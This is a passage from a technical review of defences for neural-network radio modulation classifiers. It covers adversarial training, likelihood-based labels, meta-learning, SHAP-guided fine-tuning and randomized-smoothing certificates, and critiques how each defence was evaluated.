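Adversarial training at 20 dB made the ResNet far less sensitive to perturbations. A direct 20 dB attack now lowered its accuracy by only 3.6 points, compared with 43.1 before. Its accuracy under that attack rose by 14.8 points, but its accuracy on clean signals fell by 24.7. It also lost its entire 15.6-point advantage over the smaller network on clean signals.

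Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share q of windows carries a direct 20 dB perturbation, and all errors are equally costly. Adversarial training then pays off when

$$q > \frac{\text{clean loss}}{\text{clean loss} + \text{robust gain}}$$

For the ResNet trained at 20 dB, this threshold is 24.7/(24.7 + 14.8), or 63% of windows. For VT_CNN2_BF trained at the same SPR, it is 29%. An operator who expects only occasional attacks would do worse on average with the robust ResNet. The calculation is less relevant when an attacker perturbs the few windows that matter to the receiver.

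Channel noise weakens the case for adversarial training. Under a 20 dB attack, the undefended ResNet gains 7.4 points from the noise, while the ResNet adversarially trained at 20 dB gains only 0.3. Maroto and colleagues attribute the difference to the robust network's features, which are less sensitive to small disturbances, whether adversarial or random. With the noise included, the ResNet's threshold rises to 76%.

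When Maroto and colleagues strengthened the training attack from 20 to 15 dB SPR, VT_CNN2_BF became more robust, but the ResNet became less accurate on clean signals and at every attack strength. They suspect overfitting, since a large network can learn the right answers for perturbed training windows without learning a rule that works on new ones. If so, the ResNet's robust accuracy should be high on the training set and low on the test set, but they don't report it for the training set. The indistinguishable modulations could also be responsible, though they would affect the smaller network too. Maroto and colleagues recommend tuning the training SPR instead of assuming that a stronger attack is better.

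Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean signals more for some modulations than for others. On RML2016.10a, at SNRs of 0 dB and above, the drop was mainly in two pairs. One was AM-DSB and WBFM (wideband FM), where Maroto and colleagues blame faulty data. The other was 16-QAM and 64-QAM, which a 20 dB perturbation makes nearly identical. RML2018.01a has more such dense constellations, up to 256-QAM, so the same effect probably explains part of the ResNet's drop in accuracy there.

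The direct attack in these tests was adaptive, because Maroto and colleagues computed it against the adversarially trained network and the defense had no other component. They used only one attack, so the robust accuracies are still upper bounds. The 2021 preprint also omits the sign function from the PGD update. The attack's success against the undefended networks suggests that the error is in the printed formula rather than the code, but anyone repeating the experiment should check.

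### What the robust network has learned

Maroto and colleagues call the accidental correlations that an undefended classifier relies on "non-robust features". They are easy to learn and work well on clean signals, but a small perturbation can reverse them. A network that has to ignore them becomes more robust, but it can no longer use them to classify clean signals.

To see which features a network uses, Maroto and colleagues looked at how an attack moves the symbols in a constellation diagram. They trained VT_CNN2_BF with and without adversarial training on their own dataset, where noise is the only corruption, and used FGSM at 20 dB SPR to raise the probability the network assigned to BPSK. In this setting, the best possible perturbation is known from the maximum-likelihood test. It moves each symbol closer to one of the two BPSK points.

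Maroto and colleagues plotted two signals, one of them BPSK. The perturbation against the ordinary network moved the BPSK symbols in seemingly random directions, yet made the network more confident. The perturbation against the robust network reduced the symbols' spread along the Q axis, as a maximum-likelihood test would favour, but not along the I axis. They attributed this difference to the dataset, where only BPSK and a four-level amplitude modulation have almost no Q component, which makes Q the more useful axis for recognising them.

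The attack on the robust network moved a QPSK signal's symbols further towards the BPSK points than the attack on the ordinary network did, yet only the ordinary network misclassified the signal. The plots suggest that adversarial training makes the network rely more on symbol positions, but they cover only two signals and one architecture, and they don't quantify the agreement with maximum likelihood. Maroto and colleagues also expected robust features to transfer better to unfamiliar channels, but left testing this for later work.

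### Labels from the likelihood function

Ordinary labels give a 64-QAM window probability 1 of being 64-QAM, even when noise has made it indistinguishable from 16-QAM. *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2022) replaces these labels with the probabilities that a maximum-likelihood test would assign. The receiver can't run that test on an unknown channel, but the engineer can run it during training because they generated the signals and so know the noise level and filters.

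Let $r_1, \dots, r_T$ be the received symbols after filtering and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance on each axis. Modulation $M_i$ has $|M_i|$ constellation points $s_j$. If all modulations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_i=\frac{f_i}{\sum_k f_k},\qquad f_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2|M_i|}\sum_{j=1}^{|M_i|}\exp\left(-\frac{\|r_t-s_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum allows for the fact that any point of the constellation might have been sent, and the product combines the evidence from all the symbols. (The paper prints the constant outside the product and normalises the logarithms of the likelihoods. For likelihoods below 1, that would give the least likely modulation the largest share, so it is presumably a misprint.)

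Noise makes the label less certain, as a single symbol shows. Suppose the receiver measures 0.9 + 0.2j and the only candidates are BPSK and QPSK, both at unit power. The formula gives BPSK a probability of 96% at 10 dB SNR, but only 61% at 0 dB. A full window contains many more symbols, so its label is usually closer to certain, except when the noise is strong or the constellations are dense.

During adversarial training, Maroto and colleagues calculate the label from the perturbed signal. They treat the perturbation as a little extra Gaussian noise, so they raise the variance in the label formula to σ² + ε². If a perturbation has made 16-QAM resemble 64-QAM, the label can reflect the ambiguity, so the network doesn't have to learn a distinction that has largely disappeared.

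The experiments used a ResNet, 20 modulations and 1,024-sample windows at SNRs from −6 to 18 dB. The formula doesn't apply to six of the modulations, including GFSK and the analog ones, so these kept their ordinary labels. Maroto and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which keeps the ordinary labels but drops every training window for which the likelihood test gives the wrong modulation. The test attack was PGD-7 at 20 dB SPR. The table gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

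| Training | Gaussian channel | Gaussian channel, varied transmitters | Fading channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.87 / 19.51% | 85.78 / 20.56% | 78.34 / 18.86% |
| Ordinary, likelihood labels | 86.59 / 27.30% | 86.58 / 24.08% | 78.40 / 20.00% |
| Adversarial | 57.36 / 54.71% | 59.61 / 55.45% | 50.74 / 47.15% |
| Adversarial, misleading windows dropped | 64.50 / 58.44% | 65.03 / 59.20% | 48.49 / 45.62% |
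| Adversarial, likelihood labels | 67.01 / 59.44% | 66.27 / 59.74% | 54.10 / 46.94% |

On the Gaussian channel, likelihood labels recovered 9.7 points of clean accuracy, about a third of what adversarial training had lost, and raised robust accuracy by 4.7 points. With these labels, adversarial training became worthwhile when more than 32% of windows were attacked, down from 45%. Just dropping the misleading windows, without using probabilities, gave 7.1 of the 9.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.7 of the 4.7 points of robust accuracy. Varying the transmitter's filter and the number of samples per symbol made little difference to these results.

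Fading reduced the gain. The formula assumes only Gaussian noise, so Maroto and colleagues removed the fading from each signal before applying the formula. They computed the network's perturbation from the received window, which still had the fading, so they couldn't pass the perturbed window to the formula. Instead, they computed a separate perturbation against the likelihood test and took the label from that. Clean accuracy rose by 3.4 points and robust accuracy stayed about the same. Labels from the unperturbed signal worked less well, with 49.01% clean and 45.07% robust accuracy.

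The attack was adaptive in that it used the trained network's gradients, but it was weaker than the one in *SafeAMC*. Training and testing used the same seven-step attack at the same SPR. Changing the labels also changes the network's confidence and therefore the gradients of the cross-entropy loss, so some of the rise from 19.51% to 27.30% without adversarial training could come from a less effective attack. Repeating the attack with the difference of logits ratio loss would settle this.

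### More varied training signals

Both of these studies attack the network during training, but Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, improved a classifier's resistance without such attacks. In their scenario, a transmitter perturbs its own signal to hide the modulation, and the defender is an interceptor trying to identify it. The perturbation has an L2 norm of 3 and the block has an energy of 128, so the perturbation's energy is about 7% of the block's, or 11.5 dB SPR.

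Hameed and colleagues first trained a separate classifier for each SNR, on eight modulations. At 20 dB SNR, a white-box perturbation added before transmission lowered average accuracy from 87% to 33% (averages calculated from the results for each modulation). Accuracy on 8PSK fell from 98.6% to 1.7%, but on CPFSK, a form of frequency modulation, it fell only from 100% to 96.3%. They then trained one network on signals at 21 SNRs from −20 to 20 dB. Clean accuracy rose to around 95% at high SNR, and robust accuracy also rose. They think the most likely reason is that the training set was roughly 20 times larger.

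The order of the training signals also mattered. When Hameed and colleagues started with the cleanest signals and gradually added noisier ones, a method known as curriculum learning, the network kept more than 60% accuracy even against an idealised attacker who could perturb the received signal directly. Accuracy on clean signals did not fall. This is a surprisingly good result for a network that saw no perturbations in training, so it is worth testing for gradient masking. Hameed and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a next step for the interceptor.

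*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) instead varies the attacks. Its method, meta-learning, looks for starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly to a new task. Here each task is a combination of one attack method and one substitute network, on which that attack computes its perturbations. The training repeats two steps:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{support}}(\theta),\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{query}}(\theta')$$

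The first step adapts a copy of the network to one part of the perturbed data. The second changes the original weights so that the adapted copy does better on another part. α and β are step sizes.

After this offline phase, the receiver adapts to its actual channel using a few pilot signals labelled with their modulation and many unlabelled signals. An additional network, the domain discriminator, uses the classifier's internal features to predict whether a signal comes from the old environment or the new one. The classifier learns features that don't reveal the environment but still identify the modulation. The experiment used RML2016.10a for offline training, RML2018.01a as the new environment, and seven modulations that both datasets contain. The table gives error rates under attack.

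| Offline training | No adaptation | Fine-tuning, 10 labelled windows per class | Domain adaptation, 10 labelled windows per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Adversarial with meta-learning | 53.6% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

Ordinary adversarial training helped on a different dataset, which supports the expectation that robustness partly carries over to new channels. Meta-learning helped more. Offline training took 610 seconds instead of 420, but the network then reached similar accuracy with 5 labelled windows per class instead of 15, and in 0.46 seconds instead of 1.75.

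These attacks were generated on substitute networks without accounting for the defended classifier, so they were not adaptive. They were also less new than "unseen" suggests. Of the 55 combinations of five attack methods and 11 substitute architectures, 50 were used for training and five for testing, so each method appeared in training with at least six of the architectures. The pilot signals also contain the attacker's perturbation, so adaptation gives the receiver labelled examples of the current attack. The results include neither an SPR nor clean accuracy, so they don't show how the defence affects accuracy when there is no attack.

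### Fine-tuning guided by important features

SHAP-AFT, the method in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), tries to avoid losing accuracy on clean signals by sending only suspicious windows to a robust network. A detector checks each window first and passes those it judges clean to the original classifier. It recognised about 97% of unattacked windows.

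For the remaining windows, SHAP-AFT looks for positions in the signal where the attack does the most harm. It uses Shapley values, a measure from game theory, to estimate how much each IQ sample contributes to the network's probability for the true modulation. An exact calculation would need every possible subset of the samples, so SHAP-AFT estimates the values from gradients at points between the attacked window and reference windows. It averages them over 330 labelled attacked windows and deletes the positions with the most negative averages from all windows. Finally, it fine-tunes a new classifier on 2,000 shortened, attacked windows.

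The tests used RML2016.10a at SNRs above 7 dB. With BIM in both training and testing, SHAP-AFT raised accuracy over the undefended network by about 15%, 38%, 49% and 51% at nominal ε values of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. At 0.1, the gains were about 25% for FGSM and 34% for PGD. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, SHAP-AFT outperformed the other defences by over 20%. Fine-tuning without deleting any positions was clearly worse. Using 40 labelled windows instead of 330 made almost no difference at ε up to 0.075, but lowered accuracy by about 9% at 0.1.

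The attacks were weaker than their nominal ε implies. BIM took ten steps of 0.001 to 0.004, depending on the perturbation level, so it could shift an input value by at most 40% of the nominal ε. The true SPR was therefore at least 8 dB higher than the nominal SPR. PGD started from a random shift of up to 0.3ε and then took ten steps of 0.001 at every level. At a nominal ε of 0.1, at most 0.01 of the shift followed the gradient and up to 0.03 was random.

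The attack was also oblivious, because SHAP-AFT generates the attacked windows before it trains the new classifier, so the perturbations can't take that classifier into account. Meanwhile, the defender gets labelled examples of the same attack it will face. An adaptive attacker would compute PGD through the new classifier, using only the remaining positions, and include the detector in the loss. Deleting positions wouldn't prevent this, since the same positions are deleted from every window.

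Other designs use attention, which weights some parts of the input more than others. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Zhan and colleagues that combines adversarial training with suppressing features of low importance, on the assumption that they carry the perturbation. Liu and colleagues report an improvement but give no figures and don't mention an adaptive attack, which could shift the perturbation to the features that the network keeps.

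*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* addresses a different problem, that small transformers may not benefit from adversarial training as large ones do. It trains a large transformer adversarially, then trains a compact one to reproduce its attention pattern on attacked signals. The large transformer is needed only during training, so the receiver runs the compact one alone and evaluators can attack it directly with PGD. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* trains a single network adversarially and gives it an output that flags attacks.

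### Does it protect only against the training attack?

Adversarial training uses a min-max objective, which minimizes the loss at the worst perturbation within a power limit. If that loss is low, the loss is at least as low at every other perturbation within the limit, so the network should resist them whichever algorithm finds them. A common objection is that adversarial training teaches a network to resist one attack and leaves it open to others. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained with FGSM that remains vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. This can happen if the training attack falls well short of the true maximum, as FGSM often does, or if the new attack exceeds the power limit.

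The results in *SafeAMC* partly support this reasoning. The ResNet trained at 20 dB had 28.6% accuracy under a 15 dB attack, nearly three times the undefended figure. VT_CNN2_BF was more sensitive to attacks beyond its training limit. Its accuracy under a 15 dB attack was 13.7% after training at 20 dB and 21.4% after training at 15 dB. But all of these perturbations came from PGD, so the results only cover changes in attack strength and number of steps.

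In 2026, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet with ten-step PGD at an ε of 0.16, which is an SPR of 12.9 dB if the windows have unit power, and tested it against more kinds of attack. Its accuracy fell to 30.16% under DeepFool, which searches for a small perturbation that crosses the classifier's decision boundary, and to 32.12% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They conclude that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen attacks.

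Their comparison with PGD makes this less convincing. The relative gains they report for their denoising defence imply that the adversarially trained network had about 63.5% clean accuracy and at most 35% accuracy under PGD, even at an ε of 0.1. It therefore did little better against the attack it had trained on than against the other two. The three attacks aren't equally strong, however, because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for small perturbations instead of using a fixed ε. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they made the attacks adaptive by recomputing them for the adversarially trained network.

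The results for SHAP-AFT's baselines tend to support the objection. Adversarial training did relatively well when training and testing used the same attack, but under Carlini–Wagner it did worse than adding random noise to the input before classification. These baselines were trained at a nominal ε of only 0.025, so differences in perturbation strength may explain part of the result.

A change in the attack's norm is a more serious problem than a change in its algorithm. L-infinity training only includes perturbations that change each number by at most ε. Under an L2 limit with the same SPR, the attacker can instead concentrate the power on a few samples. In the extreme case, all the power goes into one number, which changes by ε√(2W), or 16ε for a window of 128 samples and about 45ε for one of 1,024.

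The L2 norm is the more natural constraint for an attacker whose transmitter limits average power, although amplifiers also limit the peaks. An engineer can train with this constraint by replacing the inner attack with an L2 version of PGD. *SafeAMC* and the likelihood-label experiments used the L-infinity norm for training and testing, so their robust accuracies don't apply to attackers who can concentrate their power in a few samples.

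## How randomized smoothing certifies a power bound

Randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for perturbations up to a certain L2 norm, which corresponds to a limit on the attacker's average power. Unlike the robust accuracies reported for adversarial training, this guarantee holds against every attack within the limit. To obtain it, the receiver has to add noise to every signal and run the network many times per window.

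### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Take any modulation classifier f as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds white Gaussian noise η to the window x and returns the modulation that f is most likely to output:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise has standard deviation σ on each of the window's 2W numbers. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely modulation A, and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g also returns A for every window x + δ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

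$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

R is the certified radius, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.999)=3.09$. If f outputs QPSK for 90% of the noisy copies and 8PSK for the other 10%, R is 1.28σ. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$. These bounds are essential in practice because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network.

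### Why no attack within the radius succeeds

Suppose there are only two modulations. Adding noise to the window x gives a distribution of inputs centred on x, and f labels a share $p_A$ of this distribution as A. A perturbation δ moves the centre to x + δ. To guarantee the answer, one has to find the smallest share of the shifted distribution that any base classifier with the same $p_A$ at x could label as A.

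Moving the cloud makes points far along the direction of δ more likely and points on the opposite side less likely. The worst base classifier therefore labels A exactly the points that lose the most probability. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, these are the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

For this classifier, only the position along δ matters, and the noise in that direction is normal with standard deviation σ. The boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from x. The shift reduces this distance by $\|\delta\|_2$, which leaves A with a share of

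$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

A keeps its majority as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With more than two modulations, the runner-up's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, by the same argument. Setting this maximum equal to A's minimum share gives the general formula for R.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker found δ or on the architecture of f. A white-box attacker with unlimited computing power therefore can't change g's answer within R, and gradient masking can't inflate the result.

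The proof uses only $p_A$ and $p_B$, so it can't give a radius larger than R. For any perturbation beyond R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed version changes its answer under that perturbation. A particular network may still be robust well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues also give an extreme example in which g never changes its answer, yet R is arbitrarily small.

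### From votes to a radius

In practice, the evaluator estimates $p_A$ from a vote among noisy copies:

1. Scale the windows and choose σ.
2. Train f on windows with fresh noise of that strength, since a network trained only on the original windows may not recognise the noisy ones.
3. Classify a few noisy copies of x and take the most frequent modulation as the candidate A. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies.
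4. Draw n new copies and count the votes for A. The winner of the first vote may have been lucky, so reusing those votes would bias the estimate.
5. Compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$ on A's probability. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, for which 0.001 is the usual choice.
6. If $\underline{p_A}$ is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return A and $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

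The last formula sets $p_B$ to $1-\underline{p_A}$, as if every other vote had gone to one rival class. Cohen and colleagues found that, on images, most of the other votes usually did go to a single class.

The theorem requires the same σ for every input. If a receiver chose σ from each window's measured power, an attacker could influence the choice. It is safer to scale each window to unit energy and then use a fixed σ. The scaling barely changes the guarantee. By geometry, a perturbation at 20 dB SPR moves the scaled window by at most 0.1001, instead of 0.1.

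### Predicting and certifying

A receiver that only needs g's answer can use Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT procedure, which takes less computation. It classifies n noisy copies of the window and compares the votes for the winner and the runner-up in a two-sided binomial test. If the lead isn't significant at level α, the receiver abstains. The chance of returning a modulation other than g(x) is at most α. This guarantee covers only the window tested, because PREDICT doesn't certify a radius.

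In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) used this test with 20 copies and 95% confidence. One perturbed 64-QAM window received 14 votes for 64-QAM and 6 for 16-QAM, which gives a p-value of 0.115, so the classifier abstained. Another received all 20 votes for 64-QAM, a result they call certified, although they did not compute a radius. If a separate draw had chosen the candidate, 20 unanimous votes would have supported a radius of about 1.08σ at 95% confidence.

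In operation, the receiver can certify only the window it receives, which an attacker may already have perturbed. If the perturbation is smaller than the certified radius R, the original window lies within R of the received one, so g gives both the same answer. In a test, the evaluator certifies clean windows and reports certified accuracy, the share of windows that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

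An attacker can still make PREDICT abstain despite the guarantee. Suppose a window has a radius R of 3.2σ, only two modulations receive votes, and the perturbation has norm 0.9R. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to 63%. With 100 votes and α = 0.001, the winner needs about two thirds of the votes, so the receiver would usually abstain. With 10,000 votes, 63% is easily enough.

The random numbers also have to stay secret, because an attacker who could predict the noise could attack those particular copies instead of g.

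### The radius as an SPR

A radius in units of σ is hard to compare with the attacks in earlier tests, which have a stated SPR. Let $P_s$ be the signal's power per IQ sample, so that $\|x\|_2^2 = WP_s$. The added noise has variance σ² on I and on Q, which makes its power 2σ² per IQ sample. The smoothing SNR, the ratio of signal power to added noise power, is therefore $10\log_{10}(P_s/2\sigma^2)$. Dividing the window's energy by R² gives

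$$\text{certified SPR}=\text{smoothing SNR}+10\log_{10}(2W)-20\log_{10}\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$$

A lower certified SPR is a better guarantee because it covers stronger perturbations. The table gives the difference between certified SPR and smoothing SNR for n = 10,000, the number of votes *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used on RML2016.10a. All values use α = 0.001.

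| Votes for A out of 10,000 | Lower bound on $p_A$ | R | Certified SPR, W = 128 | Certified SPR, W = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ | smoothing SNR + 14.0 dB | smoothing SNR + 23.0 dB |
| 9,900 | 98.7% | 2.21σ | smoothing SNR + 17.2 dB | smoothing SNR + 26.2 dB |
| 9,000 | 89.0% | 1.23σ | smoothing SNR + 22.3 dB | smoothing SNR + 31.3 dB |
| 6,000 | 58.5% | 0.21σ | smoothing SNR + 37.5 dB | smoothing SNR + 46.5 dB |

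Even with unanimous votes, certifying 20 dB SPR requires a smoothing SNR of 6 dB for 128-sample windows and −3 dB for 1,024-sample windows. At unit power per IQ sample, these SNRs correspond to σ values of 0.35 and 1.0. For the longer window, the receiver has to add noise with twice the signal's power to guard against a perturbation with a hundredth of the signal's power. If 1% of the votes go to other modulations, the guarantee weakens by 3.2 dB.

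### Lost accuracy and longer windows

The added noise affects every window, attacked or not. A signal received at 10 dB SNR has a total SNR of 4.5 dB after smoothing at 6 dB. Cohen and colleagues found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83% to 77%, 66% and 47% as σ rose from 0.12 to 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. But more noise also allowed larger certified radii. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was zero with σ = 0.25 and 22% with σ = 0.5.

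Longer windows need more noise because each extra IQ sample adds perturbation energy. At a fixed SPR, the perturbation's L2 norm grows as √W, while the radius from a given vote stays at the same multiple of σ. σ must therefore also grow as √W, so a window of 1,024 samples needs 9 dB more noise power than one of 128.

Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise, which makes up for their higher dimension. The same is true of a radio signal if the receiver samples the same stretch faster. Doubling the sampling rate requires 3 dB more noise per sample, but averaging over each symbol then removes 3 dB more. A longer recording at the same rate contains more symbols but no more samples per symbol, and the extra symbols don't fully compensate for the noise.

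For example, suppose an ideal classifier has to tell 16-QAM from 64-QAM and knows the signal's amplitude, phase and timing. There are 8 samples per symbol, and the only noise is the smoothing noise needed to certify 20 dB. Filtering raises the SNR by 9 dB, so the short window has 16 symbols at 15 dB and the long one has 128 symbols at 6 dB. By comparing the likelihoods of the two constellations, the classifier would be right for at least 93% of noisy copies of the short windows but only about 64% of noisy copies of the long ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

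A 20 dB certificate at this noise level requires the classifier to give the same answer for more than 99.9% of the noisy copies, so hardly any long window of these two modulations could get one. Any defence would face some of this difficulty, because a perturbation at 19.2 dB can make the two modulations identical. A perturbation at 25.3 dB can do the same to 64-QAM and 256-QAM, so no method can certify correct answers for both at 20 dB.

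### Noise already in the signal

Received signals already contain noise, and Kim and colleagues point out that smoothing only adds to it. The channel's noise can't replace the smoothing noise, because voting requires many independent draws around the same window and the receiver gets only one draw of channel noise, which is already part of x. A direct-access attacker sees this draw and can design a perturbation for it. Without smoothing noise, the receiver has only the base classifier's single answer f(x), and the theorem applies only to the smoothed classifier g.

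Channel noise could still help against an attacker who can't see it. If the noise is white and Gaussian and is added after the perturbation, the formula for the shifted cloud limits how far the perturbation can lower the probability of a correct answer. But this limit is far too weak to be useful at typical powers. With SNR and SPR both at 20 dB and W = 128, the perturbation's norm is √256 = 16 times the noise's standard deviation, so a classifier that was right for 99.9% of noise draws could in principle become wrong for nearly all of them. This is consistent with the small benefit that Maroto and colleagues measured from channel noise for their smaller network.

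### What the certificate doesn't cover

A certified label can be wrong. If g labels a clean 64-QAM window as 16-QAM, a large radius only means that the label will stay 16-QAM under any perturbation within that radius. Certified accuracy excludes such windows, but the average radius over all windows includes them. The theorem gives no guarantee for perturbations stronger than R, so robust accuracy at those powers still has to be estimated by running attacks.

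The radius R limits the perturbation's power at the receiver, after it has passed through the attacker's channel. To turn R into a limit on transmit power, the defender has to assume how close the attacker can get and how favourable the channel can be.

Changes that leave the modulation intact can be large in the L2 norm. A phase rotation of 5.7 degrees moves every sample by a tenth of its magnitude, which is the full radius of a 20 dB certificate. A delay of one sample moves the window as far as a perturbation at 12.6 dB SPR would, assuming 8 samples per symbol and a raised-cosine pulse spectrum with a roll-off of 0.35. Fading, echoes and frequency offsets can move it much farther. The classifier may still identify the modulation correctly after all of these changes, but the certificate doesn't prove that it will.

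The certificate covers L-infinity limits only indirectly. If no number in the perturbation exceeds $R/\sqrt{2W}$ in magnitude, its L2 norm can't exceed R. For a 20 dB certificate at unit power, this gives an ε of 0.071, the same as for FGSM at 20 dB SPR. The guarantee doesn't improve if the attacker has a peak limit as well as a power limit. Other noise distributions can give guarantees for other kinds of change, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out a general form of the method that doesn't require Gaussian noise.

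### Classifier passes per decision

Smoothing runs the classifier once for every vote, rather than once per window. More votes allow a larger radius for the same σ, so the receiver can certify a given radius with less noise, but the benefit shrinks quickly. The table assumes unanimous votes and α = 0.001, and its pass counts include the 100 copies used to choose the candidate.

| Votes | Classifier passes | Largest R | Smoothing SNR to certify 20 dB, W = 128 | Smoothing SNR to certify 20 dB, W = 1,024 |
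|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1.50σ | −0.6 dB | −9.6 dB |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 2.46σ | 3.7 dB | −5.3 dB |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 3.20σ | 6.0 dB | −3.0 dB |
| 100,000 | 100,100 | 3.81σ | 7.5 dB | −1.5 dB |

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 votes, using a 110-layer network on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Each full-size ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Prediction with 100 votes took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The classifier abstained on 12% of clean photographs with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 votes were on photographs that g would have misclassified anyway, so accuracy was 65%, only four points below the 69% with 10,000 votes.

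Modulation classifiers tend to be smaller, but radio windows arrive quickly. At a million IQ samples per second, a receiver that classifies every 128-sample window with 100 votes needs about 780,000 network passes per second. Certification with 10,000 votes would take 79 million. An operator is more likely to certify a test set in advance and use only prediction in the receiver, or to classify only occasional windows. Training adds little computation by comparison, because adding random noise to a window needs no extra pass through the network, unlike computing a PGD perturbation.

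### Certifying without votes

Lipschitz bounds and bound propagation can certify the network itself, without adding noise or taking votes. The Lipschitz constant K limits how much a network's output can change relative to its input. In the L2 norm, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}K\|\delta\|_2$, so the highest score $z_A$ stays ahead of the runner-up $z_B$ within

$$R=\frac{z_A-z_B}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

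An engineer can bound K by multiplying together the maximum amplification of each layer. This product is usually much larger than the true K, which makes the radius very small unless training has kept K low.

Bound propagation starts with the range of each input number and calculates the range of possible values in each layer, one layer at a time, up to the output. The simplest version ignores the dependence between values within a layer, so the ranges become very wide in deep networks. Tighter versions bound each layer by linear functions of the input. If the lowest possible score for A is above the highest possible score for every other modulation, the classifier outputs A for every input in the starting ranges.

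No preprint published up to October 2026 appears to use either method to certify a modulation classifier. The closest radio example is *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026), which certifies a network that reconstructs images from received symbols. Adding a penalty on K to the training loss reduced K from 215.6 to 25.5 for the largest decoder. This lowered the guaranteed limit on mean absolute pixel error from above 1, which is useless for pixels between 0 and 1, to 0.08. In a test with two software-defined radios, the largest error was 0.082, against a certified limit of 0.128.

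Le and colleagues also handle phase rotation more efficiently than an L2 radius does. Because a common phase error rotates all symbols together, they describe it with one complex coefficient instead of a separate range for each symbol. This lowered the median error bound for the largest decoder from 0.46 to 0.27. They also mention earlier certificates for networks that select antennas, predict mobile traffic and control transmit power.

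Network size may be part of the reason nobody has applied exact verification to modulation classifiers. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the limit for exact verification at about 100,000 activations. The modulation classifier in *Binarized ResNet* (Sadhukhan, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) has 65,536 activations in its first layer alone. According to Le and colleagues, verification tools now handle networks with millions of parameters, so the approach is worth trying.

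The certification software also needs checking. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that attackers could exploit errors in earlier Lipschitz certifiers. Many of these certifiers estimate a layer's amplification by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer's weights to a random vector. The estimate can be too low, which would make the certified radius too large.

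## Randomized smoothing tried on radio signals, alone and with a filter

Researchers have mostly tested randomized smoothing as a way to train modulation classifiers. Training on noisy signals made the classifiers more accurate under attack, but guaranteeing robustness also requires a vote among noisy copies of each signal at test time. Two groups used such a vote, but neither reported a certified radius as a share of the signal's strength.

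### Training on noisy copies

Kim and colleagues trained VT-CNN2, a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on half of RML2016.10a and tested it on the other half. They added k noisy copies of each training window x to the training set:

$$x+\eta_1,\ \dots,\ x+\eta_k,\qquad \eta_j\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

They preferred this to adversarial training because the defender doesn't have to know which attack to expect.

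With k = 10 and test signals at 10 dB SNR, the networks trained with σ = 0.001 and σ = 0.005 were more accurate than the original at every perturbation power. The smaller σ worked better against weak perturbations and the larger σ against strong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how densely the copies fill the space around each training window. In 256 dimensions, a noisy copy lies about 16σ from its original, so a larger σ spreads the same ten copies more thinly over a much larger region. At σ = 0.01, the network again resisted strong perturbations better and weak ones worse.

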